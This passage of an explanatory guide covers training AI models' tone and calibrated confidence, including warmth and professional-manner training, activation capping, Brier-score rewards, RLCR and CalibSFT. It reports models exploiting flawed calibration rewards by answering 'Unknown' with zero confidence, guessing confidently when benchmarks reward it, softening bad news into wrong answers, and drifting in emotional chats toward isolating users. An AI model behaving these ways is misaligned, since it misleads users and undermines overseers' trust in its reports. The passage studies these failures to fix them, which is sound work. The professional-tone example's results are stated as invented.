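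They also combined three trained personas with three prompts. Training explained 79% of the variation in scores, and the prompt explained 21%. Chang and colleagues had found almost the reverse when they gave five prompts to five ordinary models. This is presumably because those models differed less than personas trained to be loving or malicious. A loving prompt undid most of the effect of malicious training, but a malicious prompt hardly changed the model trained to be loving.

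In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, asking for warmth in a prompt also reduced accuracy, but less than training did and less consistently. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the model. A prompt asking for warmth in every reply raised Llama's accuracy on school mathematics from 39% to 65% but lowered its accuracy on medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. Warmer prompts lowered GPT-4o-mini's mathematical accuracy from 91.5% to 84.6%, but a prompt that reserved warmth for emotional content kept it within about a percentage point of the original.

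Even after training, a model's internal state can drift away from its usual assistant character in long, emotional conversations, and the model may then encourage a user to withdraw from other people. Lambert describes a steering method that can address this, called activation capping, from work by Lu and colleagues. It measures how far the state lies along an "assistant" direction and, if the value is below a set minimum, adds just enough of that direction to reach it. If the minimum is 5, the method adds 2 to a state that measures 3 and nothing to a state that measures 6. Ordinary steering pushes on every token, whether or not the model has drifted.

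### A recipe for a professional manner

The following recipe shows how a developer might train a professional manner. Its statements, answers and test results are invented. The constitution should describe conduct, because a judge who sees only "I am professional" may simply reward formality:

- I match my tone to the occasion and the reader.
- I put what the reader most needs to know first.
- I state bad news plainly and then explain the options.
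- I say which parts of an answer I am unsure of, and I don't hedge the rest.
- I correct mistakes, including the user's, without scolding or flattery.

The model in training then writes eight answers to each prompt, with these statements in its instructions. Both answers in a pair come from this model, so it does not learn the habits of a separate teacher. A model from another developer ranks the answers, comparing each pair in both orders.

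Close pairs are especially useful, because they show what the statements mean when both answers are acceptable. Suppose a user wants to tell a customer that an order will be nine days late because a part failed inspection. The model writes two versions:

- "Your order will arrive on 14 May, nine days late, because a part failed inspection. I'll confirm shipping on Friday."
- "We regret to inform you that, owing to unforeseen circumstances, your order is delayed and will arrive on 14 May."

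Both answers have 20 words and give the same date. The second sounds more formal, but the first fits the constitution better because it tells the customer how late the order is and why. The promise to confirm shipping is acceptable only if the user mentioned it, so the judge also has to check each answer against the request.

The developer keeps only pairs of answers whose lengths differ by less than 10%, and makes sure the longer answer wins in half of them. Otherwise the model might learn to write longer emails.

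Rankings used to train formality need to cover both occasions that call for it and occasions that don't. Suppose 500 pairs come from requests for formal documents and 500 from requests for notes to colleagues. If the formal answer wins 90% of the document pairs and 10% of the note pairs, it wins 50% overall, but a reward model can still learn to score formal answers 2.2 points higher for documents and 2.2 points lower for notes. If all the pairs came from formal documents, the language model might become formal with everyone.

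A professional tone won't make answers more accurate. Shi and colleagues trained three models to use a professional tone for medical and safety questions, a direct one for mathematics and a warm one for emotional support. Accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions fell by 2 to 4 points in all three, and each did worse than a version of the same model trained to be warm throughout. They assigned tones by dataset, which is cruder than judging each request. Still, the developer should check facts separately and discard any pair in which only the preferred answer contains an error.

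Two tests would show whether the training worked. In the first, the model drafts emails to colleagues, customers and officials, and people judge whether the tone suits each reader. In the second, users ask questions with unwelcome answers, such as whether a landlord may keep their deposit under a particular clause. Each question appears once in neutral wording and once from an upset user. The developer runs both tests on the original model, the professional model and a control trained on the same pairs with the winners picked at random.

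| Test | Original | Control | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email tone suits the reader | 61% | 60% | 80% |
| Bad news correct, neutral user | 88% | 85% | 85% |
| Bad news correct, upset user | 82% | 79% | 70% |

With neutral users, the professional model does no worse than the control, so its 3-point loss probably comes from the extra training and not from its manner. With upset users, it loses another 9 points, which suggests it has learned to soften bad news until the answer is wrong or missing. The developer could add pairs in which the preferred answer gives an upset user the bad news kindly and correctly.

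Answers that avoid the question should count as failures in this test. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis support instead of answering.

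## Training calibrated uncertainty on purpose

A program can check a model's stated confidence against an answer key, but it can't check professional tone this way. A developer can therefore reward well-calibrated confidence without asking a rater which answer sounds better.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models ignore confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this keeps models guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

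Benchmarks usually give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way, while the tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know". *Nature* published a later version of the argument in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

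OpenAI's post about this research, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many mistakes.

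Kalai and colleagues propose stating the cost of a mistake in the question itself. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores 0. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 50%, a mistake costs 1 point, and a model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering. With t at 90%, a mistake costs 9 points and the same model loses 3 on average, so it should decline. Several national exams have used similar penalties.

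*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) narrows the argument. A blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question earns 0.25 points on average, so guessing always raises the expected score. On open questions, guessing clearly helps only if the model has some idea of the answer. Also, changing a benchmark affects training only where developers train on it.

The grading explains guessing better than it explains missing hedges, because a grader that checks only the date gives "1 March" and "possibly 1 March" the same point. Raters' preference for confident wording more directly explains why models leave out "possibly".

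### A reward for honest confidence

A single threshold shows only whether the model's confidence was above or below it. To reward a stated number, a developer can use the squared error, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for scoring weather forecasts. Let q be the stated confidence, and let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

reward = 1 − (q − z)²

If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

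1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting terms gives

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The model can change only the last term by changing q, and that term is zero when q equals p. The average reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence matches the model's actual chance of being right, so the reward is a proper scoring rule. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 if it states 60%. If it states 100%, it loses another 0.4² = 0.16 and averages 0.60.

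Squaring the error is essential. If the reward were 1 minus the absolute difference between q and z, the same model would receive an average reward of 0.52 when it stated 60% confidence and 0.60 when it stated 100%, so training would push it towards stating certainty. The adjusted reward that Leng and colleagues used has the same weakness.

But a proper scoring rule alone doesn't reward knowledge. A model can answer "banana" to a history question, state 0% confidence and receive the full reward of 1, while a real attempt that has a 60% chance of being right and states 60% confidence averages only 0.76.

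### Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by adding a point for a correct answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

reward = z − (q − z)²

When the model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right, p, the reward averages p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and "banana", which has no chance, earns nothing. The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and stating how probable it is. Damani and colleagues proved that the same holds for other proper scoring rules if the penalty is bounded. It fails for the logarithmic rule, whose penalty for a confident mistake is unbounded.

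The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The model reasoned about the question, answered, analysed its own uncertainty and then stated its confidence as a number. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for correctness only and asked it for its confidence afterwards.

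The table shows results on HotpotQA and average results on six other question sets that neither model was trained on. Expected calibration error (ECE) is in points.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The correctness-only model's error of 37 points equals the gap between its accuracy and 100%, so it seems to have stated near-certainty every time. Its confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.50, against 0.69 for RLCR). This was a weak comparison, since nothing in the model's training had rewarded sensible confidence estimates. A fairer comparison is with a second language model trained only to predict whether the first had answered correctly. This approach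 did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 7 points, but its ECE reached 24 on the other sets and it needed two large models.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence score lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points. Telling the RLCR model to skip that analysis raised its ECE from 3 to 9.

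An average error of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers, though less often than the correctness-only model did.

### Rewards that invite wrong answers

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models exploit a badly designed reward in practice. They trained three small models (roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters) with rewards that ranged from correctness only to scoring rules only. The table shows the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

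| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With only the scoring rule, the model stopped answering correctly at all. Doubling the squared error rewarded giving up only on hard questions. If the model has probability p of being correct and reports p as its confidence, its average reward is p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, which is better. Tan and colleagues found replies such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence, and the relative drop in accuracy was largest on the hard questions.

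The same doubled penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems, even the hard ones, and eliminated nearly all correct answers on another. The formula shows what the best policy would do, but training may never find that policy. On the second set, a reward that should have encouraged correct answers left accuracy on easy problems at 33%, compared with 53% for a reward based only on correctness.

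Tan and colleagues also showed that rewards of the RLCR kind are closely related to the exam with penalties. In this version of the exam, the examiner would draw the threshold t at random after the model has stated its confidence q, and count the answer only if q is above t. An answer given with 60% confidence would count at every threshold below 60% and at none above it. If the examiner draws low thresholds more often, with density 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² on average and a wrong one loses q², which are exactly RLCR's rewards.

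A developer can choose a different density to make the reward penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. Tan and colleagues compared several such rewards. Models rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident, and stated confidence generally fell relative to accuracy as the rewards penalised overconfidence more heavily. The exception was one model on one mathematics dataset, where it often failed to follow the required answer format.

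### Why stated confidence stays bunched

A reward can only affect the confidence values a model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for their confidence before any calibration training. All three mostly used a few high values, and fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong.

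When the researchers trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, the bunching persisted. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The cause lies in how reinforcement learning updates a model. If the model states confidence value i with probability π_i, the gradient that makes this value more or less likely is

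π_i × (average reward for value i − average reward over all values)

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a type of question, but states 95% confidence 99 times out of 100 and 60% the other time. Stating 60% gets 0.1225 more reward on average, which is the square of the 0.35 gap between the two stated confidences. But the gradient towards stating 60% is only 0.01 × 0.121, or about 0.0012, because the model does it so rarely. If the model stated both values equally often, the gradient would be 0.5 × 0.061, or about 0.031, which is 25 times as large.

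Bunching slows learning but doesn't prevent it. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark results, average AUC on mathematics rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82 after RLCR, although they stress that the model got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones during training.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. The model answers each question 50 times. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target still matches the 60% success rate. The researchers train on the same number of examples for each target value. They train the model to imitate the reasoning only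 when the answer was right, so it can learn to give wrong answers lower confidence without learning to reproduce the reasoning behind them.

With this preparation, RLCR's ECE fell from 14.5 to 8.6 points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on other subjects, and accuracy rose slightly. Four other reinforcement learning methods also improved. Outside mathematics, CalibSFT alone made the model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it works better as a first step than as a replacement for reinforcement learning.

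### Answers without a key

All of these methods mark a short answer as right or wrong. A biography may contain thirty claims, some of them accurate, and no answer key covers the whole text. Kalai and colleagues could treat any biography with even one falsehood as an error, but they note that counting the false claims would be more natural.

In 2024, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal used a simulated listener to train a model called LACIE. The model, acting as the speaker, answers a question, and the listener estimates the speaker's confidence from the wording. As Damani and colleagues describe it, the speaker's reward depends on that estimate. Training favours wording that the listener rates as confident when the answer is right and unsure when it is wrong. Tan and colleagues report that this led the model to abstain more when unsure.

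Band and colleagues applied a similar idea to longer texts in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. A simulated reader sees a passage and estimates the answers to related questions. The reward depends on how good those estimates are, so the developer needs an answer key for the questions but not for the passage.

ChatGPT's answer to a question about Kalai's doctoral thesis shows how this could work. When his group asked for the thesis title, ChatGPT gave a wrong title and dated the thesis to 2002 instead of 2001. Suppose a reader of that answer is 90% sure that Kalai finished in 2002. The squared-error reward is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If ChatGPT had written "in the early 2000s", the reader might have put only 30% on 2002, for a reward of 0.91. The vaguer wording gets a higher reward because it misleads the reader less. If ChatGPT had known the correct year, stating it would have raised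 the reward further.

A developer could also reward the model based on whether the simulated reader makes the right decision. In the medicines case, the reader would either take both medicines or call a pharmacist. That decision matters more to the user than a percentage, but someone has to decide how bad each mistake would be.

Listener-based training depends on how closely the simulated listener matches real readers. People treat a plain statement as a confident one. If the simulated listener took it as neutral, the speaker would learn to leave out warnings that real readers need. The speaker could also learn phrases that lower the simulated listener's confidence but mean little to people.

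More recent work mostly returns to expressing confidence as explicit numbers. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method in which a model attaches a confidence score to every sentence of a long answer, and a judge decides whether each sentence is correct. Readers can then see which sentences to check, provided that the judge can tell whether a sentence is correct.

### Ranking direct, hedged and missing answers

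Developers can also use ordinary preference pairs to train how a model expresses doubt, if they have a clear ranking of the possible responses. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Right-or-wrong grading scores the last three the same.

A model can't know in advance whether it is right, so when it should hedge depends on how much each outcome is worth, not just on their order. In an earlier example, a right answer was worth 1 if direct and 0.8 if hedged, while a wrong answer was worth −1 if direct and −0.5 if hedged. If not answering is worth 0, the best choice depends on the chance of being right, as the first row of the table shows. The second row lowers the value of a wrong answer to −5 if direct and −2 if hedged, which might suit the medicines question.

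| Cost of mistakes | Give no answer | Hedge | Answer directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | below 38% | 38% to 71% | above 71% |
| High | below 71% | 71% to 94% | above 94% |

Both rows follow OpenAI's order, yet a model that is 75% sure should answer directly in the first case and hedge in the second.

To turn the order into training data, a developer could have the model answer questions with known answers and write a direct and a hedged version of each answer. The developer would then mark the direct version as preferred when the answer is right and the hedged version when it is wrong, so no rater would have to judge the wording.

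However, counting every pair equally would make the model too direct. On questions where the model is right 60% of the time, the direct version wins 60% of the pairs, so a Bradley-Terry reward model scores it 0.41 points higher than the hedged version. But with the ordinary values above, hedging is better at 60%, because hedging a right answer loses 0.2 while failing to hedge a wrong one loses 0.5. If the developer weights each pair by the size of that loss, the direct version gets a total weight of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the hedged version gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the reward model scores the hedged version 0.51 points higher.

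OpenAI has not said whether it builds preference pairs this way. In its March 2026 evaluation, it reports that newer models do better on honesty and transparency, and that later GPT-5 models score in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance with the Model Spec. An overall score doesn't measure whether a model hedges on the answers it gets wrong.

### From a calibrated number to calibrated wording

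RLCR scores the answer's correctness and the model's numerical confidence, but not the answer's wording. A model could write "The treaty dates from 1648", state 55% confidence, and receive no penalty for leaving the doubt out of its sentence.

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing uncertainty expressed in words when they trained a version of RLCR in which the model chose "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a percentage. CalibSFT helped here too, lowering the ECE on mathematics from 17.7 to 15.9 points, but percentages in one-point steps gave an ECE of 8.6. Three labels are too coarse to match many different success rates. The labels were also added to the answer, and the study did not test whether training on either format changed the wording of the answer itself.

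There is some reason to doubt that it would. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the same model could be much worse calibrated in one format than in another. The post-trained Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters had an ECE of 68 points when it gave percentages and 46 when it chose phrases from "very low" to "very high". Part of that gap may come from how the researchers converted phrases to numbers, but calibration in one format is still a poor guide to calibration in the other.

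A developer could easily test whether RLCR also calibrates a model's wording. They would train a model with RLCR, ask it ordinary questions without requesting a number, and have readers estimate how likely each answer is to be right. If the readers' estimates were no more accurate than before training, RLCR would have calibrated only the model's numerical confidence. The developer could then train the wording separately, for example with pairs in which the preferred answer hedges only when the model's calibrated confidence is low.

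### Calibration after more preference training

Damani, Tan, Wang and their colleagues measured calibration immediately after training for it. None put the calibrated model through another round of ordinary preference training, as a developer might do to improve its tone, so it is unknown whether the calibration would last. Reward models tend to score answers that state high confidence above those that state low confidence, which suggests that some calibration would be lost.

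Suppose a calibrated model is right 60% of the time on some questions. It states 60% confidence in nine cases out of ten and 95% in the tenth, and a reward model scores answers stating 95% 0.1 points higher. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of stating 95% by e², or about 7.4. The model would then state 95% in 45% of cases, and its average confidence would rise from 63.5% to about 76%, with no change in accuracy.

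Keeping the calibration reward during preference training could prevent this. The squared error lowers the 95% version's reward by 0.1225 points on average, slightly more than the 0.1 points the reward model adds. The optimal policy would then state 95% in about 7% of cases. The developer would need questions with known answers in every round of training, and a calibration reward large enough to outweigh the reward model's bias. Training for calibration last is simpler, but it might undo some of the tone that the raters preferred.
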